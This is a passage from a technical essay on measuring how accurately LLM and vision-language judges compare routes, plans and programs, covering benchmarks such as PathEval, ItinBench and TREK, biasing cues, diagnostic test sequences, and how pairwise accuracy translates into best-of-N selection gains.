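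MacGregor's experiments tested judgments of length only at gaps so small that most people would have to guess. A larger gap might easily outweigh the effect of a crossing. The model of order bias used for the discrimination curve can also describe this effect, with the head start b given to the tour without a crossing. Suppose a person's errors in judging each tour's length have a standard deviation of 5% of the optimum, and the tour with the crossing is 1% shorter. A 66% preference for the other tour then implies a head start of about 4%. At a gap of 10%, this person would be right 81% of the time when the shorter tour had the crossing, compared with 92% when neither tour had one. Testing people at several gaps would show whether the effect of a crossing stays constant, as this calculation assumes.

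### Vision-language models as judges of paths

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models as Evaluators in Path Planning* (Aghzal, Yue and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a machine version of MacGregor's test. The researchers wanted to know whether models that plan routes badly might still be useful for evaluating them. Their benchmark, PathEval, shows a model two paths through a maze or another set of obstacles, both of which avoid the obstacles and reach the goal. The model chooses the path that better suits a scenario, such as a truck that can't easily make sharp turns or a Mars rover that must save energy.

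The researchers tested nine models on 1,050 pairs in three ways, showing them only pictures, only seven measurements of each path, or both. The measurements include the path's length, number of sharp turns and distance from the obstacles. The table gives results for four models, with the mazes drawn from above.

| Model | Pictures only | Pictures and measurements | Measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|
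| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50.1% | 52.4% | 51.4% |

With pictures alone, only GPT-4o did clearly better than chance. Most models improved greatly when given the measurements as text, so they could evidently identify the properties that mattered but couldn't read them accurately enough from the pictures. Training results support this explanation, because after training on 13,500 pairs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B still scored 52% from pictures but reached 96% with the measurements.

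Most scenarios involve several goals, and the measurements don't combine them into a single total. The model has to weigh the goals without being told the trade-off, so this is not quite a test with stated values. Some labels may also be wrong. In the example the paper prints, the answers for two of the three scenarios contradict the measurements beside them. Such errors can't be common, since GPT-4o's answers matched 89% of the labels using only the measurements.

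GPT-4o also strongly favored the second path, choosing it in 772 of the 1,050 pairs and in 792 when Aghzal and colleagues reversed the order. Given its accuracy, the 772 choices imply that it was right about 90% of the time when the second path was better and only 43% of the time when the first was. Under the model of order bias, it would have scored about 71% without this preference.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4o judged one property at a time, including which path was shorter. The experiment used the original test pairs and three new sets with progressively larger differences.

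| Property | View | Original pairs | Small difference | Medium difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | From above | 58% | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| Path length | 3D | 70% | 91% | 86% | 94% |
| Number of sharp turns | From above | 76% | 80% | 77% | 60% |
| Number of sharp turns | 3D | 73% | 84% | 70% | 55% |

The rows for path length resemble a discrimination curve. Accuracy on the original pairs may have been low partly because many of those paths were almost equally long. In the printed example, the lengths are 243.46 and 243.75, a difference of 0.1%. But the three levels compare the two paths only with each other, and not with the shortest possible path, so they don't give a threshold gap as a percentage of the optimal length.

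When judges compared paths by their number of sharp turns, accuracy fell as the difference between the paths grew. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that turns are harder to count on paths that have more of them. A tester should therefore check that accuracy rises with the difference before fitting a curve that assumes it does.

GPT-4o sometimes ignored the stated objective too. It favoured the shorter path even in a scenario where a firefighting robot should cover as much ground as possible. A test in which the shorter path is always better would not reveal this error.

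Two other studies test vision-language models as judges. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026), models choose among drawn robot paths according to a stated preference, such as staying near an object. *GridWM-Judge* has models judge whether an agent succeeded at its task, and reports that their verdicts change with the wording, the order of the evidence and how the scene is drawn. Neither study measures whether a judge can identify the more efficient of two successful routes.

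### Producing a good route is a different skill

Recent benchmarks mostly measure how well current models produce solutions. In *EgoPathBench* (2026), a model sees a scene from a robot's viewpoint and chooses a route through marked points. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 41.7% of the tasks when any walkable route was accepted, and on 10.0% when the route had to suit a robot 0.6 m wide. The ten models tested often chose a permissible first step and then failed to complete the route. These results don't show how well the models would compare two finished routes, a task that requires no search.

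In *ItinBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models plan trips and also asked people to choose between the plans. The benchmark contains 500 requests for trips to Philadelphia lasting two to four days. For each request, a model selects hotels, restaurants and attractions and arranges the visits. Wang and colleagues then calculate how much further the traveller goes than under the best arrangement of the same places.

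In the version shown in the table, the models received places that already matched the traveller's wishes and text stating which ones are close together. The last column is from a separate comparison, where 12 volunteers each saw ten sets of four valid plans, one from each of four models. Each plan came with a text and a picture of the route.

| Planner | Extra distance | Share of volunteers' choices |
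|---|---|---|
| A* search | 0% | – |
| Mixed-integer program | 0% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 7.5% | – |
| Greedy rule (nearest place next) | 9.2% | – |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 35.8% |
| Mistral Large | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not reported | 19.2% |

The first two rows confirm that ordinary optimisation methods completely solve the routing part of the task. These rows are baselines for producing routes, and they also show that a tester could get exact labels for pairs of routes through the same places.

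Wang and colleagues conclude that their measurements agree with the volunteers' preferences. Among the three models with a reported distance, the order of preference matches the order of extra distance. But with only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, and GPT-4o's lead over Mistral Large is only 43 choices to 37. The distances are also averages for each model, not values for the plans the volunteers saw.

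The volunteers were asked only which plan they preferred, so they could also choose for other reasons, such as differences in the four plans' hotels, restaurants or attractions. Even a volunteer who cared only about distance might disagree with the measure, because a 30 km itinerary in the best possible order has no extra distance, while a 12 km itinerary through different places may have 20%.

A second comparison suggests that route length mattered little. The volunteers chose among four plans that one model had produced for the same request under different conditions. The paper names the model as GPT-4o in one place and o1 in another. Asking for an efficient route reduced the average extra distance from 38.0% to 28.5% for GPT-4o, or from 24.0% to 9.1% for o1. Yet the volunteers chose the plans made with this instruction 19.8% of the time and those made without it 20.5% of the time. They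 preferred plans from the two conditions in which the model was given places filtered to suit the traveller. The four published shares total 104%, so at least one is wrong, but small corrections would not change this pattern much.

The ItinBench comparison measures which itineraries people like. To test whether people can recognise an efficient itinerary, a tester would have to show them the same places in two different orders and ask which route is shorter.

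### Why TREK uses fixed rules

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of judges to check travel plans. The benchmark has 800 travel requests, 533 of which have a feasible solution. The program checks each plan against an artificial database of flights, hotels, attractions and car rentals, confirming, for example, that every booking exists, that the traveller can get from place to place in time and that the trip stays within budget.

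Qi and colleagues justify this choice by citing evidence that LLM judges are biased and that their verdicts vary between prompts and runs. They also argue that a judge's score can't guarantee that a traveller could carry out the plan. Fixed rules give the same result every time, and anyone can inspect them. Every request also has a reference answer, checked by people, that earns full marks under these rules, so a low score can't be due to an impossible standard.

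The best model, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median of 15 models was 6.6%. These figures don't show how accurately an LLM judge would have assessed the same plans. The case against LLM judges rests on earlier research.

TREK's rules mainly concern validity. Trips costing 1,400 and 1,900 both satisfy a budget of 2,000, so the budget check doesn't distinguish them.

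### The missing experiment

The studies above don't provide a full discrimination curve for the total cost of valid plans, routes or schedules. MacGregor kept the gap below 2%, Aghzal and colleagues didn't relate path length to an optimum, and the questions about removable actions don't involve cost. The following experiment would produce the full curve.

1. Create 200 routing problems with 20 cities each and a certified shortest tour. For each problem, make one pair of crossing-free tours at gaps of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the optimum, and one pair of equal length. Most pairs should contain two suboptimal tours.

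2. Show the same pairs in four forms: as pictures, as lists of coordinates, with a table of distances, and with the total lengths printed. Report a separate curve for each. A model may fail to see that a drawn tour is longer but have no trouble adding up its legs from a table. In both orders, the four forms require 11,200 verdicts from each model.

3. Give people the pictures and ask which tour is shorter. Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem*, offer a precedent, since they asked people to compare tours and select the best. At MacGregor's pace of ten seconds per pair, 20 people could judge all 1,400 pairs once in about 12 minutes each.

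4. Add plans and schedules that are inferior in the two different ways. At each gap, compare the optimum with a plan that has removable steps and with one that has none, keeping the number of steps similar. For schedules, use avoidable idle time and a poor order of jobs. A judge that only checks steps should do well on the first kind of pair and score about 50% on the second, however wide the gap.

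5. Vary how much working the model may do. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses three conditions on a harder version of ACPBench: an immediate answer, written reasoning, and a workspace where the model can keep notes in files. A fourth condition could allow the model to run code. With coordinates or a distance table, a short program can calculate both totals exactly, so results with code should stay separate from results without it.

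## Finding out why an evaluator misses a gap

A discrimination curve shows how wide a quality gap must be before an evaluator notices it, but not why the evaluator misses narrower ones. An LLM judge might pick the longer of two delivery routes because it was weighing something other than distance, wasn't given the distances, or added them up wrongly. Each cause has a different remedy. To identify it, the tester can show the judge the same pairs several times, adding one kind of help each time, and see which kind raises its accuracy.

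### The sequence of changes

The judge first sees two valid routes on a map without distances. The tester asks only which is better, and the judge must answer immediately. The tester then adds the following, keeping all earlier additions.

| Step | What the tester adds | What a rise in accuracy implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The criterion, as in "Which route has the shorter total distance?" | The judge was not attending to this kind of quality |
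| 2 | Missing data, such as a table of distances | It lacked information |
| 3 | Room to reason in writing before the verdict | It could not do the comparison in one go |
| 4 | A calculator or a tool for running code | It made mistakes in the arithmetic |
| 5 | The true total for each route | It could not work out the totals, even with the tool |
| 6 | The optimum, for reference | It needed a yardstick |

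If accuracy is still low after step 5, the judge can't apply the result. It may ignore the totals, assume the higher number is better, or prefer one position so strongly that the totals don't affect its choice.

The order runs from least help to most. If a tester printed the totals first, accuracy would probably jump, but the tester wouldn't know whether the judge had needed the criterion, the distances or the arithmetic.

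Step 6 should add little in a pairwise test, because the order of two routes doesn't depend on the optimum. If it does help, the judge may not have been reliably treating lower as better, or may have been calling ties when the difference was small. The optimum is more useful to an evaluator that scores one solution at a time, since a length of 110 km means little on its own.

Showing a judge the optimal tour without its length can mislead it. In the six-city example, the tours of length 6.83 and 7.41 each share four of their six legs with the optimal tour. A judge that scored tours by counting shared legs would give both the same score, although their lengths differ by 9.8% of the optimal length.

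Reward models that output a score directly can't reason in writing or run code, so the tester can use only the steps that change the input.

### Two judges with the same starting score

Suppose two judges each give one verdict on each of 200 pairs of routes with a quality gap of 10%. The better route comes first in half the pairs, and the judges can't declare ties. The accuracies in this example are invented.

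| Help given so far | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| Criterion | 84% | 57% |
| Table of distances | 87% | 60% |
| Written reasoning | 90% | 73% |
| Code | 98% | 97% |
| Both totals | 99% | 99% |
| Optimum | 99% | 99% |

Judge A could already estimate lengths fairly well from the map but was choosing on some other basis. Naming the criterion fixes most of the problem and takes no extra effort. It barely helps judge B, which improves only when it can write out its working and run code.

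Because both conditions use the same pairs, the tester should count the verdicts that changed. Judge B's rise from 57% to 60% is a net gain of six correct verdicts. If 16 verdicts went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the standard error of the net gain is about √26, or 5.1, so the rise could easily be noise.

A step that brings no improvement doesn't rule out the cause it tests for. Judge B might also have been ignoring distance at the start, in which case naming the criterion could not help until the judge could calculate. The tester can check by rerunning the pairs with the distances, reasoning and code but without the criterion. If judge B's score falls back towards 56%, it has both problems. If the score stays near 97%, judge B was already using distance as a criterion and only failed at the calculation.

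When ties are allowed, each step also needs equal-quality pairs, so that the tester doesn't mistake a looser decision criterion for better perception.

### Evidence from existing comparisons

Nobody appears to have run the full sequence on pairs of valid solutions. The closest comparison is in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which adds a rubric, a reference answer or written reasoning to the same prompt, one at a time. It tests small Qwen 3 models on pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, each made up of a preferred response and a rejected one. The table gives accuracy for the largest model tested, which has 4 billion parameters.

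| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| With a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| With a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| With reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The best remedy depended on the kind of question. The rubric helped most on safety because, according to Jayarao and colleagues, safety judgments apply a policy with specific rules. On the reasoning questions, the rubric added just over one point, while written reasoning added 19. The sequence is meant to detect this pattern, although these pairs mostly test something other than ranking two valid solutions.

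In programming, Jiang and colleagues also found that models that reason at length judge code better, which they attribute largely to the models checking their own work. For step 4, a literature review called *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that a code-execution tool raised one judge's agreement with the ground truth from below 42% to about 72%. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge trained to alternate between reasoning and running Python. The tester should record whether the judge actually ran any code, because a judge that leaves the tool unused will show no improvement even if its arithmetic is poor.

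The information a judge is given can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports this for three judges on seven benchmarks, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. It also found that a reference answer helped on questions with a single answer, but in news summarisation, adding a correct reference summary to the source article undid most of the benefit of showing the article. Routing and programming tasks also have many acceptable solutions, so a reference could do harm there too, perhaps by encouraging the judge to favour solutions that resemble it.

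Judges also don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by them. A judge might likewise disregard a certified optimum if it rates a different route as best.

### When the judge may have another view of quality

There is a strong objection to treating a low score at the start of the sequence as a failure, because doing so penalises the judge for not sharing a criterion that nobody mentioned. A judge asked only which of two programs is better may choose the slower one because it is easier to read and maintain, and many programmers would agree. Even with routes, a supervisor could reasonably prefer 110 km to 100 km if the longer route left more time to spare before each delivery deadline.

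The objection is right that the starting score shows which solutions the judge favours when the prompt names no criterion, not whether it can detect that one is faster or shorter. A low score after step 1 needs a different explanation, because step 1 tells the judge what to compare. On CodePrefBench, naming efficiency in the prompt raised two small judges' accuracy by about four and nine points, so using a different criterion explained only part of their errors.

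A judge with a defensible view should also apply it consistently, and the tester can check whether it does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' standards shifted between pairs of answers to the same question. The problem was substantially reduced when the judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair. A tester can ask for such a rubric before showing any solutions. If the rubric puts readability first and speed second, the judge should pick the faster of two equally readable programs.

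*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) gives an example of a judge with unstable priorities. Qwen3-4B compared a correct program with one it judged inefficient but safer, and chose the inefficient one. Zhao et al. then added a note saying that the correct program came with detailed step-by-step reasoning, but left the code unchanged. With the note added, the judge treated the inefficiency as decisive and chose the correct program. The note should not have changed how the judge weighed safety against speed.

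A clearly stated criterion may not fully override a judge's habits. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models criteria that sometimes favoured the response most people preferred and sometimes the other one. The models could follow both kinds, but they were markedly less accurate when the criterion went against the popular choice.

The tester can look for the same effect by reversing the question. A judge that can tell which program is faster should be about as accurate when asked for the slower one. A judge that favors one program for other reasons will tend to pick it both times, which makes one of the answers wrong. If a judge picks a different program each time but gets both answers wrong, it has probably misjudged the speeds.

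### Notes that sway judges of code

A judge may know the criterion and have the data but still respond to an irrelevant cue. Zhao and colleagues tested twelve such cues on CodeJudgeBench's pairs of correct and incorrect responses. They attached a short note to whichever response came first, for example that it was a "refined revision" or that its author had a confident tone. The correct response came first in one run and second in another. The table gives results for two small judges on the code-generation pairs.

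| Judge and note on the first program | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, "refined revision" | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |

The notes barely changed the averages. But with the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program about 92% of the time, almost regardless of which program was correct. A tester who reported only the average over both orders would miss this.

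The accuracies for Qwen3-4B need some caution because they count only the pairs on which it gave a usable verdict, which was 44% of pairs across all tasks. The third judge, an unspecified GPT model, was much more accurate, but on pairs of unit tests with the correct one first, a note about that test's "rich formatting and engaging trivia" still lowered the model's accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

Notes usually had more effect on harder pairs. When the correct program came first, the "refined" note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 94.4% to 97.6% on easy code-repair pairs and from 43.0% to 61.6% on hard ones. Notes may also sway the judge when two valid solutions differ only slightly in quality, since it has little evidence for choosing between them. No one has tested this with solutions of known quality.

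### Explanations that shift the decision criterion

Solutions often come with an account of how their author produced them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how such accounts affect five LLM judges that accept or reject another model's work. They wrote 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets all the user's requirements or violates one. The judges always saw the customer review that revealed the violation. Some recommendations came with no account of the work, and others came with accounts of increasing detail. The most detailed accounts claimed that the assistant had double-checked the requirement at issue.

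The judges rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% without an account to 60% with the most elaborate one. Sensitivity stayed roughly the same, so the accounts mainly shifted the judges' decision criterion towards rejection. The effect varied between judges, with false rejections rising from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-next-80B but only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6.

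A second part of the experiment resembles step 2 of the sequence. The reviews did not say which restaurant they described, and this was the stated reason for about 60% of the false rejections. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, that reason no longer appeared. With the most elaborate account, Qwen3-next-80B's false rejections fell from 96% without labels to 65% with them. This was still far above the 25% it reached with labels and no account, so the missing labels were not the only cause.

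Cai, Wang and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026). They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. The main set has 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
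| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in average sensitivity. The judges also accepted more correct answers, which kept the drop in overall accuracy below two points. Knowing the subject only partly protected them. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly by themselves, yet persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0 point.

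The two studies differ in their tasks, instructions and judges, so it is unclear why the shifts go in opposite directions. In both, judges gave a verdict on one answer at a time. In a pairwise comparison where both solutions came with equally good explanations, a greater willingness to accept would apply to both and largely cancel out. The danger is greater when only one solution has an explanation, or when a reward model scores solutions separately. Neither study tested valid solutions of different quality.

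### Repeatable but biased verdicts

Asking a judge the same question several times doesn't reveal these problems, because a biased judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which compares verdicts with human preferences, Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but the share of comparisons it awarded to the first response was 19.2 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away. The least biased judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 0.2 points away.

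A misleading cue can make a judge's verdicts more consistent. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on 58.6% of the code-generation pairs without a note. Adding the note about a confident tone raised this to 86.1%, because the judge was following the note.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer responses, with a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. But they measured both biases on general preferences and turned off built-in reasoning in models that had it, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason about routes or code.

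Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that most of the position bias and inconsistency researchers measure comes from pairs of solutions similar in quality. Two judges' biases are therefore comparable only if they are measured on pairs with the same quality gap.

The tester can put every cue on the same scale by treating it as a head start, like the one for tours without crossings. Suppose, as in that example, that the errors are 5% and the head start is 4%, but that the head start now goes to the route with the note "refined revision". The model then predicts the following accuracies.

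| Quality gap | No note | Note on the better route | Note on the worse route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 80% | 39% |
| 10% | 92% | 98% | 80% |

Between two equally good routes, this judge would pick the one with the note 71% of the time. Moving the note from the better route to the worse one lowers accuracy by 41 points at a 2% gap and by 18 points at a 10% gap, although the note gives the same head start in both cases. To measure the head start a note gives with a real judge, the tester would attach it to each route in turn, show the routes in both orders, test several gaps, and include pairs of identical routes.

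## What a judge's accuracy implies for selecting and training on its verdicts

Developers often generate several solutions to a task and keep the one a judge scores highest (best-of-N selection). They also train models on judges' verdicts. In both cases, the harm from a wrong verdict depends on how much worse the preferred solution is than the rejected one. If shorter routes are better, preferring a 101 km route to a 100 km one does little harm, but preferring a 130 km route does a lot. Accuracy on pairs counts both errors equally, but under certain assumptions it still predicts how much a developer gains by following the judge.

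### From pairwise accuracy to the gain from selection

Suppose that, within one task, the candidates' true quality and the judge's scores are jointly normal with correlation r. Each then follows a bell curve, and expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. Take two candidates at random. Let u be the difference in their true quality and w the difference in their scores, each divided by its standard deviation. Then

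w = r × u + √(1 − r²) × z

where z is a standard normal error independent of u. The judge is right when u and w have the same sign.

Plot u on the horizontal axis and z on the vertical axis. Because u and z are independent and standard normal, the point (u, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. If the first candidate is better, u is positive and the direction lies between −90° and 90°. The line w = 0 has slope −r / √(1 − r²), so it runs at an angle of −arcsin(r), and w is positive above it. The judge is therefore right in an arc of 90° + arcsin(r) out of 180°. In radians,

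accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

and so r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). An accuracy of 75% gives r = sin 45°, or about 0.71, and an accuracy of 60% gives r = sin 18°, or about 0.31.

Now let the judge choose among N candidates whose quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A candidate whose score is t standard deviations above average has an expected quality of μ + rσt. Let e(N) be the expected value of the largest of N independent standard normal variables, which is also how far above average the top score is expected to be. The expected quality of each choice is then

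random choice: μ

judge's choice: μ + rσe(N)

perfect choice: μ + σe(N)

The judge's gain over random choice, divided by a perfect judge's gain, equals r. A judge with 75% accuracy therefore gets about 71% of the possible gain, and one with 60% accuracy gets about 31%, regardless of the number of candidates.

For example, suppose a planner has eight delivery routes whose lengths have a standard deviation of 5% of the optimal length. Since e(8) is about 1.42, picking the shortest route instead of a random one saves an average of 7.1% of the optimal length. Picking the route that a 75% accurate judge prefers saves 5.0%, and using a 60% accurate judge saves 2.2%.

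Adding candidates is an inefficient way to make up for a weak judge, because e(N) grows slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the formulas for accuracy and gain and applies them to judges with accuracies of 61.5% and 79.4%. The weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match the stronger one with eight.

### When the formula fails

The formula can be badly wrong if quality is skewed. Suppose one of eight routes is 100 km long and the other seven range from 110 to 111 km and average 110.5 km. A judge that orders the seven long routes correctly but ranks the short one last is right on 21 of the 28 pairs, or 75%. It picks the 110 km route, which is longer than the average of all eight. Another judge always ranks the 100 km route first and guesses the order of the rest. Its accuracy is only 62.5%, but it always picks the best route.

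Shared errors also matter when they favour candidates with a particular trait, because only an error that is the same for every candidate cancels out. Suppose one of eight routes, chosen at random, carries the note "refined revision", and a judge ranks the routes perfectly except that it always puts that one first. Its accuracy is 87.5%, which the formula converts into 92% of the possible gain, but the route it chooses is no better than one picked at random.

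A judge's rare errors matter more when it selects from many candidates. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A very high score can reflect high quality or a large error. If errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, adding candidates keeps raising the expected quality of the choice. If very large errors are common enough, the choice eventually becomes no better than random, and if errors are largest for poor candidates, it can become worse than random. In one simulation where adding candidates eventually lowered the quality of the choice, the judge still had a rank accuracy of 82.8%.

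Such failures seem uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. In a separate experiment, they hid the maths question from a reward model and showed it only the answers. The share of correct choices was highest with four candidates and six percentage points lower with 256. These tests used tasks with right and wrong answers, so the failure rate could differ when a judge chooses among valid solutions.

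### Best-of-four selection with GPT-5 as the judge

Ties cause another departure from the formula, because a developer has to choose at random among candidates with the same top score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses per prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 separately scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the data.

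GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses. But choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt recovered only 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would bring. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. Some prompts drew better responses than others from every model, and these differences accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge that detected only which prompts had good responses would have a high overall correlation but would choose at random among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, GPT-5's correlation was 0.27.

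Landesberg also shows that the share of gain recovered equals r under normality, which predicts 27% here. He attributes the shortfall to ties and possibly to errors that aren't normally distributed or that vary with quality. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs. Its accuracy was 67.6% if ties are left out and 55.2% if they count as half right. From these accuracies, the formula would predict recovering 53% and 16% of the possible gain, so a tester who ignored ties would greatly overestimate the judge's usefulness.

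The formula worked better in a comparison of five judges on 500 prompts. The share recovered was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
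| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Easy comparisons can hide a judge's weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the gain it recovered rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though its ability to choose among the original four responses had not changed.

### Whether pairwise judging helps

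Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both responses from each of 7,000 pairs at once and asked which was better. The table compares these verdicts with the ones implied by the scores it gave each response separately.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Gain recovered when choosing from two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

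When GPT-5 scored two solutions separately and gave them the same score, but their reference scores differed, direct comparison identified the better one 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many solutions that its separate scores left tied. Its accuracy in direct comparisons rose with the gap in quality, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones.

Both figures for gain recovered equal twice the accuracy minus 100%, to within rounding. That formula gives the share of gain recovered only if every pair has the same quality gap. Direct comparison was more accurate on wide gaps, so it probably recovered more than 61.2%. However, 500 of the pairs included an unhelpful response, which made the task easier.

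The advantage disappeared in a small test with four candidates, where the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the two results are not comparable. A developer choosing from four candidates should therefore test both methods with four candidates instead of relying on results from pairs.

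None of these responses had a computable objective, and Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only a proxy for quality. For routes or programs, a tester can use true lengths or measured running times to calculate the share recovered.

### Replacing measurements with verdicts

Lee and colleagues study AI agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the one whose predictions score best. Running a program can take hours, so they trained a judge called ForeCritic to choose between programs without running them. Its training data were 5,000 pairs labelled by the programs' measured test scores. ForeCritic picked the program with the higher measured score in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, and in 71.5% of those in which it had seen neither program during training. General-purpose LLM judges were right 53% to 62% of the time.

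ForeCritic was then used in three agents. In AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced running candidate programs during the search, and in ForeAgent it replaced an LLM judge. The experiment was repeated with Jev, a general-purpose decision model that was right on 56.0% of the pairs. The table shows average scores over ten tasks.

| Agent | Original method | With Jev | With ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 |
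| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 |

ForeCritic roughly maintained or improved the scores and made the agents 4.4 to 7.5 times as fast. Jev lowered the scores of all three agents, even though it was better than chance. A judge that is better than chance can still do harm if it replaces a more accurate method, which may explain this result. By the formula, Jev's accuracy of 56% corresponds to only 19% of the possible gain. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores identifies the one with the better test score on 72.2% of pairs, which corresponds to 64% of the possible gain.

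This evidence is limited because Lee and colleagues ran each task only once, and the averages combine different metrics, including some for which lower is better. ForeCritic also gave a probability with each verdict. That probability was above 90% for 38% of the pairs, and 95.2% of those verdicts were right. As a compromise, an agent could accept those verdicts and run both programs for the remaining pairs.

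### Why a judge may stop helping as candidates improve

Random-pair accuracy depends on the candidates as well as the judge. Consider again an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of s = 5% of the optimum, which gives it a threshold gap of 4.8%. If the candidates' quality has a standard deviation of σ, then

r = σ / √(σ² + s²)

The table applies this formula to best-of-eight selection. The last two columns give the average saving over a random choice, as a share of the optimum.

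| Spread of candidates (σ) | Accuracy on random pairs | Judge's saving | Perfect saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
| 5% | 75% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 2% | 62% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Early in training, a model may produce routes of very different lengths, and this judge reliably identifies the good ones. If training makes all the routes better and more alike, most of the remaining differences in length fall below the judge's threshold gap. Its verdicts are then close to guesses, even though it is as sensitive as before. Once the spread in route lengths is well below 5%, halving it cuts the judge's saving to about a quarter.

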